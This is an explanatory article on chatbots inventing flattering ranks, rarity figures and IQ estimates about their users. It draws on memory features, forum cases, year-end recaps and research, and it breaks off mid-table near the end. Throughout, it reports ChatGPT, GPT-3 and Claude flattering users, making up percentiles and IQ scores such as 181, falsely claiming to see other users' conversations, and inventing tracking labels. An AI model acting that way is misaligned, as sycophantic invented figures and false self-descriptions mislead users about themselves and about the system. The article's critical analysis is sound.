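# Do chatbots invent flattering facts and figures about their users?

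## What a chatbot can and cannot know about its user

Chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, sometimes make unsupported, flattering claims about their users, such as a rank among all users, an IQ score or a discovery that supposedly passed its tests. One user described such a case in a post titled *ChatGPT says I am rare and nonlinear* on the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ChatGPT had praised the user's way of thinking and asking questions as unusual enough to help in developing better AI. When the user asked for a percentage, ChatGPT said there might be only a few hundred such people among millions. The user could not tell whether this was flattery or a research finding.

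It could only have been a finding if ChatGPT had something to base it on, and that depends on how these products work.

### How a model writes a reply

A chatbot is a product built around a language model, a program that predicts which piece of text comes next. The developer trains the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well. More training follows, including preference training, which rewards replies that people (or models imitating people's judgments) rate highly. After that, chatting with the model does not ordinarily change its internal numbers.

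When a user sends a message, the product's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives, including the company's instructions, the conversation so far and any stored notes. The model uses that text to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

A chatbot's statements about a user can draw on its training or on the context. Training supplies general knowledge about the world but nothing about a particular user, unless that user is a public figure, so any other information about the user has to be in the context. The model generates digits the same way it generates words, so "top 2%" can appear in a reply even if nothing was counted. Counting happens only if the product gives the model a tool for it, such as a program that runs calculations,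 and the tool still needs data.

A hallucination is a fluent statement presented as fact that is false or that nothing available to the model supports. A made-up number that happens to be right is therefore still a hallucination. An invented figure is a hallucinated number, rank or percentage, stated as if someone had measured it when no measurement was made or available.

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating the user beyond what the evidence warrants. It can occur separately from hallucination, as when a chatbot calls a dull poem brilliant or gives the wrong year for a battle without flattering anyone. The answer on the Hugging Face forum was both sycophantic and hallucinated. It also contained a self-description, meaning anything a chatbot says about itself, including its abilities, actions, accuracy and other conversations. Telling a user that few others are like them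 implies that ChatGPT can look across its other conversations and compare.

### What the product holds about one person

By default, a model starts each conversation with no information from earlier ones. Companies address this with memory features, which save notes about a user or the user's past chats and add them to that user's later conversations.

ChatGPT's early memory feature was very simple. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, described it as a few extra lines of text pasted invisibly into the context. His own short list of notes recorded that he was a Python programmer with a Mac, did some speaking and consulting, and had built several open-source tools. When he tried a prompt, then popular, that asked ChatGPT to name one thing he might not know about himself, it credited him with a natural ability to create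 tools that were robust and "unexpectedly resourceful". Willison compared the reply with the notes and concluded that the praise was based on his having mentioned some projects.

In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's whole chat history. *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) explained how this worked, based on *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, an investigation by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of earlier conversations, and the software inserted it into the context at the start of every new chat. Willison extracted the summary by asking ChatGPT for the text under four headings, word for word. Three of the sections described his preferences, his past topics and facts about his life, including his fondness for pelicans. The fourth, "User Interaction Metadata", had twelve entries and included most of the numbers. A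 month later, the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced the list in *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025) as a warning about surveillance.

Six of the twelve entries record Willison's country, app, account name, local hour, device details and subscription plan. The other six are statistics:

| Entry | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Average conversation depth | 2.5 | His own conversations |
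| Average message length | 3957.0 | His own messages |
| Days active | 2 in the last 1 day, 8 in the last 7, 11 in the last 30 | His own use |
| Age of account | 237 weeks | His own account |
| Share of chats by model | 63% o4-mini-high, 19% o3, the rest spread over other models | His own past conversations |
| Topics and "interaction quality" | 40% for the largest topic; 25% good quality, 7% bad | His own last 121 messages |

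Every percentage in the list is a share of Willison's own activity, and nothing in the list ranks him against other users. A model can infer from the 63% that he favored o4-mini-high, but not whether other users favored it more. The entry on interaction quality comes closest to a grade, but it does not define quality, leaves 82 of the 121 messages unlabeled, and gives no figure for anyone else.

Some entries are also hard to interpret even as facts about Willison. One records activity on two days out of one, which is impossible. The average message length has no unit, and Willison recommends pasting source material into the chat, which would raise the average without showing deeper thinking. An age of 237 weeks puts the start of the account in late 2020, about two years before ChatGPT existed, so the entry presumably counts his account with OpenAI. A model that treated it as years of ChatGPT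 use could wrongly praise him as a pioneer.

It is reasonable to treat the metadata in Willison's list as real, even though he got the list by asking ChatGPT about itself and the chatbot could have invented it. A model is unlikely to have guessed his account name and the exact version of his phone's software, and Rehberger found profile entries of the same kind. The notes in the other sections may contain errors. David Vandervort, a commenter on Schneier's blog, ran the same prompt and found several past conversations misdated, one by a year.

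Vandervort then asked what the information implied about his personality, and ChatGPT gave him scores on the five-factor model, a standard way to rate people on traits such as extraversion. Psychologists normally get those scores from a questionnaire and interpret them by comparing the person's answers with other people's. Vandervort mentions only a prompt about the stored summary, not a questionnaire.

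Users who later tried to see the summary were refused for different reasons. One commenter reported in June 2025 that ChatGPT responded that the prompt would expose other users' personal information, although Willison's list had contained only his own data. Another was told in July that the sections came from internal notes.

### Memory features in late 2026

The products have since gained access to much more. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a new version of ChatGPT's memory, in which a background process combines many conversations into notes about the user and keeps revising them. The announcement, OpenAI's *Dreaming*, includes examples such as a user's camera equipment, a vegetarian diet and a trip to Singapore, which the notes should put in the past tense once it is over. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the possible sources are past chats, saved memories,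 the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT may also use the name on the account.

*What does ChatGPT remember about you?* analyzed 12,112 memory entries from 766 users and found that most were mundane preferences or work context, though some held medical details or signs of financial distress. Users don't request every entry, and Dash and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a user tells the system to remember from what the system infers by itself.

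Gemini can draw on the most personal data from outside its chats. As documented by Google in March 2026, its "Personal Intelligence" feature can use past chats and, if the user connects them, Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history and data from Search and Maps. Personalization from past chats began reaching free users in February, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). In November, Google started showing users a summary of what Gemini remembers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, lists the summary's categories as background, relationships, work, interests and preferences.

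Claude saves its memory as separate topics that the user can open, edit or delete. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says these topics usually cover a person's role and projects, the people and places in their life, and how they like to communicate and write code. By default, the memory leaves out sensitive matters such as health and religion. On paid plans, Claude can also search the user's earlier conversations, and the search appears as a step in the chat.

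None of these companies lists comparisons with other users among the information its memory feature provides. This does not prove that no such comparison ever enters the context. OpenAI warns that its memory summary is incomplete and that the sources shown under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. But the material OpenAI describes resembles Willison's metadata in that it adds more and more detail about one person without providing anyone to compare them with.

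### What a percentile needs

A percentile is the share of a defined population that scores below a person on a defined measure. As a formula:

percentile = 100 × (members of the population who score below the person) ÷ (all members of the population)

Calculating a person's percentile requires a measure that gives each person a score, a reference population to rank them against, and the person's place among that population's scores.

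A chatbot can sometimes meet all three requirements. If a man gives his height and asks how he compares with other men in his country, the measure is clear, health surveys have published the distribution, and he has supplied his own value. The published figures may be in the model's training data, or it may find them by searching the web, so its answer can be sound.

Willison's average message length of 3,957 is only part of what a ranking needs. It would also need the same statistic for other people, and someone would have to choose which people to include. His average might be unremarkable among professional programmers who paste in whole files, but extreme among people who use ChatGPT for recipes. A phrase like "top 1%" doesn't specify the comparison group.

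The Hugging Face user's figure had no basis, because there is no known scale of "nonlinear" thinking and so there were no scores for the user or anyone else. The figure is also imprecise. "A few hundred among millions" could mean 300 people among three million, which is one in ten thousand, or 300 among 300 million, which is one in a million.

OpenAI says it may use conversations from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns the setting off, so other people's chats may have shaped the model that wrote the reply. But training adjusts the model's internal numbers without storing a list of users that the model could count, or a score for each user's originality. OpenAI keeps usage records and can calculate ranks from them, as it does in its year-end summaries, but a model can report such a rank only if the software or the user puts it into the context.

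### Where a flattering figure comes from

Three different things can lie behind a flattering number in a reply. They look alike on the screen, and the remedies differ.

The model may have invented the figure. An invented figure, such as the few hundred among millions, appears in neither the context nor published knowledge.

A chatbot may also accept a claim that the user supplied. If someone writes that they scored 140 on an IQ test, for example, the chatbot may base its next ten replies on that score. The score may be true, but the chatbot is wrong to treat it as established. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar behavior with 200 questions built around plausible but false memories, to see whether a model would endorse something that was not in its memory store. Another model graded the answers from 0 (complete deference) to 100 (complete resistance). GPT-4o-mini, a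 small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 68 with no memory attached and between 22 and 27 with each of four add-on memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 26 to between 14 and 17. Adding a store of real memories therefore made both models more likely to confirm false ones. These are old models, and the memory systems were not the ones built into ChatGPT or Gemini, so the size of the effect may differ in current products.

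The remaining possibility is that a chatbot cites a real figure but inflates its meaning. A user in *Year End Review of My AI Use* reported that ChatGPT's annual summary put them in the top 1% by number of messages. That rank is real, but it becomes misleading when a chatbot presents it as a rank in intelligence or creativity. Josh Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes the same kind of mistake without the flattery. Gemini might see hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and wrongly conclude that the user loves golf, when the user is there because they love their son, who plays it.

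Memory features can make these cases hard to separate later. If ChatGPT saves the line about an IQ of 140, the note can turn up months later in a new conversation as a bare fact about the user. An invented rank can return the same way, because past chats include the chatbot's own replies. The user may have deleted the original conversation by then, but in both ChatGPT and Claude, that does not automatically delete the memories saved from it.

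## Claims that a user is rarer or better than other users

In May 2025, ChatGPT told the user who wrote *ChatGPT says I am rare and nonlinear* that people like them were a "few hundred among millions". This doesn't give a percentage, because 300 people are one in 10,000 of 3 million users but about one in 1.7 million of 500 million. Looking up the real number of users doesn't help much, because ChatGPT's answer gives no reason to assume that either the number of such people or their share stays the same as the total grows. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, according to the OpenAI, Duke and Harvard study *人们如何使用ChatGPT* ("How People Use ChatGPT"), and 1.2 billion in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). With 1.2 billion users, each of these people is one in 4 million if there are still 300 of them, but there are 120,000 of them if their share is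 still one in 10,000.

Despite suspecting "AI sugarcoating", the user was thinking about turning the conversations into an "Existential Portfolio" on how nonlinear people talk to language models.

### A calculation with invented inputs

ChatGPT sometimes explains how it arrived at a figure for a user's rarity. In *GPT claims I am a singularity in the system*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user described spending two months developing "Codex Mode", a private system of symbols and paradoxes that had supposedly changed how ChatGPT works. ChatGPT put the chance of another user independently creating such a system at one in 100 million.

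It assumed there were 100 million users. It then estimated that 0.1% of them (100,000 people) can treat a contradiction as productive, 0.01% (10,000) speak in "recursive" patterns, 0.005% (5,000) tie those patterns to symbols, and 0.0001% (100) can change the system's behavior by talking to it. Finally, it estimated that one in 100 million, or a single person, can design a complete system of this kind.

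The multiplication is correct, but ChatGPT cited no survey or test for any of the rates, and it labeled the user total "hypothetical". The first four filters don't affect the result. ChatGPT calculated each as a share of the full 100 million, not of the people who passed the previous filter, so the result depends only on the last rate, which it set at one divided by the assumed number of users. ChatGPT called the user "singular", but the same rate would give seven such people among 700 million users.

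ChatGPT also claimed that it would have noticed anyone similar, writing, "I only see one coherent source pattern: yours." It could not see other people's sessions. Another forum member then accused the user of copying, claimed to be the "One and Only Singular Origin", and reported that ChatGPT had advised legal action.

### Tracking and research interest

A chatbot can also set a user apart by claiming that its maker has noticed them. The user who started *Does GPT tag users at the account level?* on the same forum had spent about a month repeating prompts and recording how the answers changed. ChatGPT suggested that the user might belong to an experimental group and produced what looked like internal labels, including "system_probe_user" and "review_queue_routed". It also said the account might be tracked and the conversations later used for research.

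The user tested this by deleting all conversations and stored information and starting again. ChatGPT still described the user as part of a "test group", which the user took as a sign of account-level tracking.

If the deletion was complete, the test shows that the claim didn't come from saved notes. But OpenAI might have attached a hidden label to the account, or the model might give this sort of answer to anyone who asks this sort of question. Deleting the history can't distinguish between these two explanations, because the same person asked similar questions before and after. Asking the questions from other people's accounts would be more informative.

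Other forum members offered some informal evidence of this kind. One said that GPT-4o, ChatGPT's standard model at the time, had repeatedly given them made-up classifications, although the metadata they had seen contained only technical details and general account statistics. They found that o3 and o4-mini-high, which reason before answering, rejected the classifications.

The user had also run one prompt three times and assumed that whatever recurred was true, but a model with a strong tendency toward a wrong answer will repeat it. A leading question like "Am I part of an experiment group?" also makes a yes more likely each time, as the user partly recognized. A first-person account in *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* describes the same problem, in which leading questions kept producing leading responses.

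OpenAI does sometimes show users two replies and ask which is better, and it may train on their chats. One member of the thread saw such requests in every chat, and another saw them nearly every day. So a statement like "your conversations may be used for research" can make a user sound special even when it is true of a huge number of people. After hearing from the others, the user wrote that they would otherwise have kept believing that everything was tracked at the account level.

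In *A Story of a Gullible User Who Tried to Contact OpenAI Staff*, a self-described amateur recalls being delighted when ChatGPT praised their "rare and unusual questions". The praise led the user to ask stranger ones. ChatGPT then said the user had made a critical discovery about the system and should report it to OpenAI. The user did so without checking with other people first.

### An uncommon mix of topics

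In 2026, ChatGPT gave another user a list of the rarest kinds of prompt, including new branches of mathematics, legal systems for immortal beings and fictional academic fields. It described some as categories it had "seen only a handful of times". It told the user that they, too, asked "a relatively uncommon mix of questions", moving between Christian theology, psychology, identity, AI consciousness and art. It said that many other users ask mostly practical questions.

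That last remark, that people mostly want practical help, is about right. Practical advice makes up 28.1% of ChatGPT requests and writing another 21%, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). But a model can guess this without having seen anyone's chats, and the phrase "seen only a handful of times" falsely implies that it had been keeping track.

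ChatGPT supported the compliment by saying that the combination of topics was less common than any one of them. The same is true of nearly everybody's topics. People who discuss both theology and art are a subset of those who discuss theology, so there can't be more of them.

Each added topic can only make the group smaller. Suppose that one user in ten discusses each of five topics, and that interest in one has no bearing on interest in the others. Then one user in 100,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) discusses all five. Someone who asks about football, gardening, taxes, cooking and dogs would be just as rare as the theologian with an interest in art. Among 1.2 billion users, 12,000 people would still have each combination of interests. The real number for theology, identity and the rest is probably higher, because people who like one of those subjects often like the others.

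### A comparison without a number

Zorina Khan, an economics professor at Bowdoin College, describes a subtler case in *Lies, Damned Lies and AI Sycophancy* (2026). When Khan criticized Claude for agreeing too readily, Claude agreed and added that Khan had "continually been making astute observations". Khan pointed out that this was more sycophancy, then asked whether someone else who put the same question after different prompts would get the same response.

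Claude began reasonably, writing that the response would almost certainly differ because the earlier conversation shapes each reply. It then wrote that most users don't push back or catch contradictions, and that the "median version" of itself was therefore probably "less honest, less rigorous, and more sycophantic" than the one Khan had been talking to.

Claude invented no figure here, and it did say "probably". But by referring to a median, it implied that conversations had been ranked by honesty and that Khan's was in the better half, when it had only Khan's conversation to judge from.

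Part of the claim, that most users don't push back, can be checked against research. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used automated classifiers on 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January. In 15.8% of them, users questioned reasoning that didn't hold up, and in 8.7% they checked facts. These figures fit the claim, but the study counted conversations rather than people, and it couldn't detect users who checked an answer elsewhere without mentioning it. Some conversations may also have contained no bad reasoning to question.

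The other half of Claude's argument, that pushing back makes it more honest, is less well supported. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, around the time of Khan's exchange, and looked at those in which people wanted personal guidance. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* reports that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't.

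The figures don't prove that Khan's objections made Claude more sycophantic. A person defending their side of a quarrel with a partner wants Claude to agree, whereas Khan was objecting to agreement, and the two kinds of pushback could have opposite effects. But the figures also don't support a general rule that Claude is more honest with people who push back. The best evidence about Khan's own conversation is the transcript, which shows that Claude flattered Khan again after Khan complained about flattery.

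Such comparisons can affect how people see themselves. According to *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The participants also viewed those chatbots as unbiased.

### Top 1% by messages sent

The ranks in ChatGPT's year-end recap are real. OpenAI launched the recap on December 22, 2025, modeling it on Spotify Wrapped, the music service's annual listening summary. Euronews (2025) reported that the recap gives totals for messages, images, the user's "chattiest day" and the em-dashes exchanged with the chatbot. It also includes a poem, a joke award and a description of the user's chat style.

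OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page, explains that its servers generate the recap from the user's chat history, mostly when the user opens it. Users qualify only if both memory settings are on and they have been active enough. The page doesn't explain how OpenAI calculates the ranks. The obvious method is to sort accounts by their number of messages for the year, which wouldn't require a language model to judge anything.

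OpenAI doesn't say on that page which accounts it ranks users against either, and the choice could change a user's rank. Suppose there were a billion accounts, of which 200 million were active enough for a recap. The account with the five-millionth highest count would be in the top 0.5% of all accounts, but only the top 2.5% of the active ones. A place in the top 1% is also less exclusive than it sounds, since 1% of 700 million is 7 million people.

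Other comparisons in the recap are easily mistaken for this one. A writer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's attempt at Spotify Wrapped is more embarrassing than any song list* was among the first 0.7% of people to use ChatGPT, which is a rank by joining date. *Ask Anything* reports that its author was in the top 0.1% by activity and was a "Strategist", a personality type that the recap assigned to about 3.6% of users. Friends and Reddit users supplied approximate shares for the other types, from 23% for Navigators down to 1% for Scholars. The author writes that the types "all sound equally flattering", and some users have to be in the smallest group of any such scheme.

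Message counts alone don't measure quality. One person might describe a problem carefully in a single message and get a good answer. Another might need twenty messages for the same problem, because their first request was vague or ChatGPT kept making mistakes, and would rank higher as a result. In Android Authority's *ChatGPT's new year end recap made me feel a bit ashamed* (2025), a journalist in the top 1% took the rank as a sign of wasted time.

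ChatGPT took a more generous view of another user's recap. In a reply that the user published, it turned top 1% by messages into "outworking 99% of users in sheer cognitive reps", as if each message were a repetition in a gym. It found something to admire in the other figures too:

| Figure in the recap | ChatGPT's interpretation | A plainer explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 29,860 messages, top 1% | The user produces thought while most people consume | Many short messages or repeated attempts would have the same effect |
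| 5,291 chats | Inventors and strategists think this way | The user may open a new chat for every small question |
| Among the first 15% of users | Early adopters set the culture | 15% of 700 million users is 105 million people |
| 68,610 em-dashes | The punctuation of Nietzsche, manifestos and founders | The total includes the chatbot's own em-dashes |

A chatbot can also add invented figures to a real rank. In *Year End Review of My AI Use*, ChatGPT estimated that an average user sends 150 to 250 messages in total, and that the user's 14,000 or so were 50 to 90 times the average. It labeled its conclusions "non-flattering, factual". The OpenAI, Duke and Harvard study reports 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users. That is about 26 per user per week, or over 1,300 a year, so 14,000 would be roughly ten times the average. This yearly average is rough, since occasional users would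 lower it, but it is far higher than ChatGPT's estimate.

ChatGPT also guessed that 10,000 messages would put someone in the top 0.1%. The recap placed the user with 29,860 messages only in the top 1%, although it did display "top 0.1%" for *Ask Anything*'s author. If both ranks use the same measure, the real cutoff is probably far above 10,000.

Homemade recaps may lack even a real rank. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT now offers a year-in-review* suggests prompts that ask ChatGPT to analyze a year's queries and write its own "Wrapped" summary, and TGRT Haber's *CHATGPT özeti için Spotify Wrapped promptu girerek 2026 yılına göz atın*, published in Turkey in December 2026, describes a similar prompt for 2026. These prompts don't give the model message counts for other users. If the summary includes a "top 1%", the model has made it up, though it may look like a figure from the official recap. Users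 can easily confuse the two recaps because they can also open the official one by asking ChatGPT for it.

### What a model can infer from its training text

The best defense of these remarks is that a model has, in a sense, read more than any person and may be able to tell when someone's writing is unusual. This is plausible. Predicting text requires learning what is typical, and the model's own probabilities provide a measure of how far a passage departs from that. The measure is called surprisal:

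surprisal of a word = −log₂(probability the model gave that word)

A word the model gave a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word it gave a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A high average surprisal over a long passage means the passage was hard to predict, given the text the model learned from. Chatbots don't ordinarily report this average when they call someone's style unusual, but the judgment can draw on the same learned patterns. Training on some users' chats could also give a model a rough sense of what people ask chatbots.

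A chatbot may be justified in telling a user that few people would connect two particular ideas, or that a sentence has an odd structure. If it points to the ideas or the sentence, the user can judge the remark and search for earlier examples.

ChatGPT can't work out how a user ranks among other users by comparing their writing with books and websites. Those aren't a sample of its users, and most people type differently in a chat than they write for publication. The user's other writing may also be quite ordinary. Even if ChatGPT correctly judges a passage to be unusual, that doesn't show how many people could have written it.

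Unusual writing is also not necessarily good. A string of random letters is harder to predict than most sonnets, and a confused argument can be hard to predict too. A clear explanation may be valuable because it follows a familiar order.

Whether a chatbot's claim that a user is rare is good evidence depends on how often it says the same to ordinary users. Suppose 10,000 people ask ChatGPT whether they are rare, and only one of them is. If ChatGPT recognizes that person but also calls 20% of the others rare, about 2,000 people will hear that they are rare, and it will be true of one. The 20% is hypothetical, but even a much lower rate would make the compliment nearly worthless as evidence.

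Researchers can make real comparisons by collecting many people's conversations and asking the same questions about each. Anthropic has a separate tool for this, which uses Claude to read a sample of chats and answer a fixed list of researchers' questions. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 American adults chose to share, sorted into 28 subjects. Health is the most common, making up about one conversation in ten. A chatbot that searched the web could cite that figure and accurately tell a user who never asks about health that they are skipping the most popular subject.

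## IQ scores estimated from chat histories

An IQ score compares a person with others who took the same test. Many ChatGPT users have asked for one without taking a test. In a widely shared prompt, users ask ChatGPT to act as a "veteran psychometrician", a specialist in mental testing, and estimate their IQ from past exchanges. They also ask for three strengths, two "growth areas" and an inspiring 200-word conclusion.

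The web developer Besworks found the prompt on Reddit and published ChatGPT's full answer in *ChatGPT Knows Your IQ*. ChatGPT first cautioned that no text exchange can replace a standardized test. It then estimated an IQ of 135–145, which it called "gifted to highly gifted", and cited Besworks's clear thinking, problem-solving, self-reflection and technical skill. The strengths it listed included a "rare and powerful" ability to see systems. The growth areas were also compliments. ChatGPT said Besworks was a perfectionist, had a vision too large for one person, and innovated so fast that health and cash flow might suffer. Near the end, it wrote, "The world needs more minds like yours."

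Some of ChatGPT's response was presumably based on earlier chats, since it mentioned a particular web programming feature and a game engine that Besworks was building. The prompt also asked for inspiration, so the praise at the end is no surprise, but nothing in the prompt asked for a high number. A commenter, Michael Jones, said that he and his girlfriend, who used ChatGPT only to find recipes, both got the same response. Besworks doubted this, and Jones didn't post the answers.

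Other users got similar numbers. Saad, in *AI has evaluated my brain*, published an estimate of "135–145 (top 1%)" in August 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025), Josh Whiton asked about IQ in deliberately misspelled, ungrammatical English and got 130–145. ChatGPT added that comparing Whiton to most people "almost insults" the mind Whiton was developing.

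Whiton's answer appeared around the time of a faulty ChatGPT update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 25 update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. The update can't explain Saad's score, which came months afterward. Three published answers don't show what score ChatGPT typically gives, since people who get an ordinary score such as 98 are less likely to post it.

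### The score of 181

GPT-3, a predecessor of the models in ChatGPT, gave a much higher score with almost no information about the user. In a conversation posted in the thread *My IQ is 181* on OpenAI's community forum, the user asked GPT-3 who it was and whether it could measure their intelligence. It immediately estimated an IQ of 181.

When the user objected that they had only just started talking, GPT-3 cited "millions of sensor data points" on the user's online activities. The user asked how it knew the IQ score was theirs, and it replied, "You have sent 1000000 conversations to me." The user then asked it to recall just one, and it said this would take a few minutes. The conversations didn't exist, but the user didn't know that and called the exchange "scary".

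Another forum member began with the same two questions. This time GPT-3 generated a promise of a controlled experiment, a question about whether the person had ever thought about the future, and the verdict "found wanting". The first user's settings allowed a lot of randomness in word choice, so the same opening could lead to very different replies.

The 181 is clearly invented, because two short questions contain no useful evidence of anyone's IQ. The estimate for Besworks is harder to judge. ChatGPT had some real information about Besworks, so the estimate's validity depends on how much that kind of information can reveal about a person's IQ.

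### How a test produces a score

On a standard IQ test, everyone attempts the same kinds of task under the same instructions. The publisher first gives the tasks to a norming sample, a group chosen to represent the population. The sample for one edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used test with verbal and non-verbal parts, had 2,450 people, according to Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*.

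A psychologist then compares a person's result with those of people the same age. The scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. In simplified form:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (person's result − age group's mean) ÷ (age group's standard deviation)

If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, and high scores quickly become rare:

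| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.0 | 1 in 44 |
| 135 | 2.33 | 1 in 100 |
| 145 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 181 | 5.4 | 1 in 30 million |

The range ChatGPT gave Besworks runs from fairly uncommon to very rare. A norming sample of 2,450 would contain about three people at 145 or above. Finding one person at 181 would take roughly 12,000 samples of that size, so the test has no data to support such a score.

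The chatbots also got percentages wrong. GPT-3's output put an IQ of 181 above 99% of the population, but a score of 135 is enough for that. ChatGPT's answer to Whiton put 130–145 above "98–99.7%" of people, but a score of 145 is above 99.87%. The 99.7% may come from the rule of thumb for the normal curve that 99.7% of people score between 55 and 145.

People who try an IQ prompt may be brighter than average, but probably not by enough to justify these scores. Scientific American gives a mean of 113 for college-educated Americans. If the prompt's users had that mean and the usual spread, only about one in 14 would score 135 or higher.

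A chat also lacks the conditions that make test results comparable. *Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results* (2023), which criticizes attempts to give chatbots an IQ, points out that the tests depend on assumptions about working memory and earlier exposure to the questions. A chatbot user can spend a day on a message, look things up or paste in someone else's text.

### What writing reveals about ability

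Writing contains information about ability. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) used essays by British children born in a single week of 1958. At age 11, they wrote about 250 words imagining their lives at 25. Wolfram used an OpenAI model to convert each essay into 1,536 numbers representing its content, and added several hundred measures of vocabulary, readability and errors. Wolfram then trained statistical models to predict the children's ability scores from these data, and tested them on children left out of the training.

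The essays explained 57% of the variation in general ability. Teachers' assessments did slightly better at 62%, and genetic data much worse at 15%. For non-verbal ability, the essays explained 37%, and for the level of education reached by age 33, they explained 26%. These percentages are a statistic called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

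An R² of 0.57 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It implies a typical error of about 10 IQ points (15 × √(1 − 0.57)), compared with 15 points if you guessed 100 for everyone.

That is a real improvement, but a prediction of this quality would still need a margin of about 19 points on either side to include the true score 95% of the time. A ten-point range like Besworks's would include it only about 39% of the time.

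High estimates should also be rarer than high scores. An essay is imperfect evidence of IQ, so the best prediction from an impressive one should be pulled toward the average. About one person in 260 has an IQ of 140 or more, but a model as accurate as Wolfram's would predict such a score for only about one in 5,000. If a chatbot regularly gives ordinary users a range centered on 140, its estimates don't account for the uncertainty.

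ChatGPT probably can't match Wolfram's accuracy, because the children all wrote on the same subject and the statistical models learned from thousands of essays paired with test scores. Wolfram warns that results from children born in 1958 may not apply to people today. Wolfram also cites an earlier analysis in which admission essays from 60,000 University of California applicants explained up to 49% of the variation in SAT scores. That result may not apply to other people either, because the applicants were a select group writing for a particular purpose.

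### What chatbots can infer without special training

In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) gave seven chatbot models a group's message logs from Slack, a workplace messaging service. The models judged how well each person knew particular technologies and concepts, and 27 people rated their own knowledge of the same items from 0 to 100. The average difference between a model's estimates and the self-ratings ranged from 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33 for GPT-4o.

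Self-ratings are unreliable, so some of that error may come from the ratings rather than the models. The participants had sent from 3 to 10,819 messages, but once the models had a modest number, additional messages didn't reliably improve the estimates. Much of what people write at work is small talk or scheduling, and a long ChatGPT history may likewise contain little evidence of ability.

There is more research on personality, mostly using the five-factor model. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, told GPT-4o to act as a social psychologist, much as the IQ prompt tells ChatGPT to act as a psychometrician. The best correlations between its estimates and people's questionnaire results were between 0.25 and 0.29. When the researchers gave it fewer of each person's Twitter posts, the correlations fell toward zero while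 its stated confidence stayed fairly high. In a set of student essays, it was more confident about higher scores, although these were, if anything, less accurate.

Some methods work better. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model that guided the conversation and asked follow-up questions reached correlations of 0.38 to 0.58. Participants judged its results to be as accurate as the questionnaire's, even though the two differed significantly on agreeableness and extraversion. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, by Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, also reports favorable results from seven commercial models, using people's spontaneous thoughts and video diaries.

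Real ChatGPT histories also contain usable signals. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 people and trained a model to sort the users into three levels of each personality trait. The model beat chance in several cases. Its best accuracy was 61%, and it did better with longer histories, according to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*. Unlike ChatGPT answering an IQ prompt, this model was trained on chats from users whose questionnaire results the researchers knew.

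If a chatbot's IQ estimates correlated at only 0.27 with test scores, their typical error would be over 14 points, hardly better than guessing 100 for everyone. They might well do better, because ability seems to be easier to detect in writing than personality. The essays in Wolfram's study explained 57% of the variation in general ability but only 3% to 11% for traits such as school motivation and occupational ambition. A chatbot may therefore have some reason to think that a user is above average, but it doesn't have enough to narrow the score to a ten-point range.

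### How to test the estimates

Researchers could check chatbots' IQ estimates against real test scores. They would recruit several hundred people who had recently taken a standard IQ test, including many with average and low scores, and give a chatbot each person's chat history. They would first remove any mention of IQ scores or degrees, so that the model couldn't repeat what the user had said. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used this approach for other characteristics. After the researchers removed messages in which 1,057 ChatGPT users identified themselves, a model could still infer country and gender well, and age less well.

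The researchers would then request each IQ estimate several times, in separate conversations, and compare the answers with the test scores. No single measure would be enough. Suppose the participants had a mean IQ of 105, none scored above 140, and the chatbot told every one of them 140:

| Check | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Average distance between estimate and test score | 35 points |
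| Spread between people | Standard deviation of the estimates across participants | 0, although their real scores differ |
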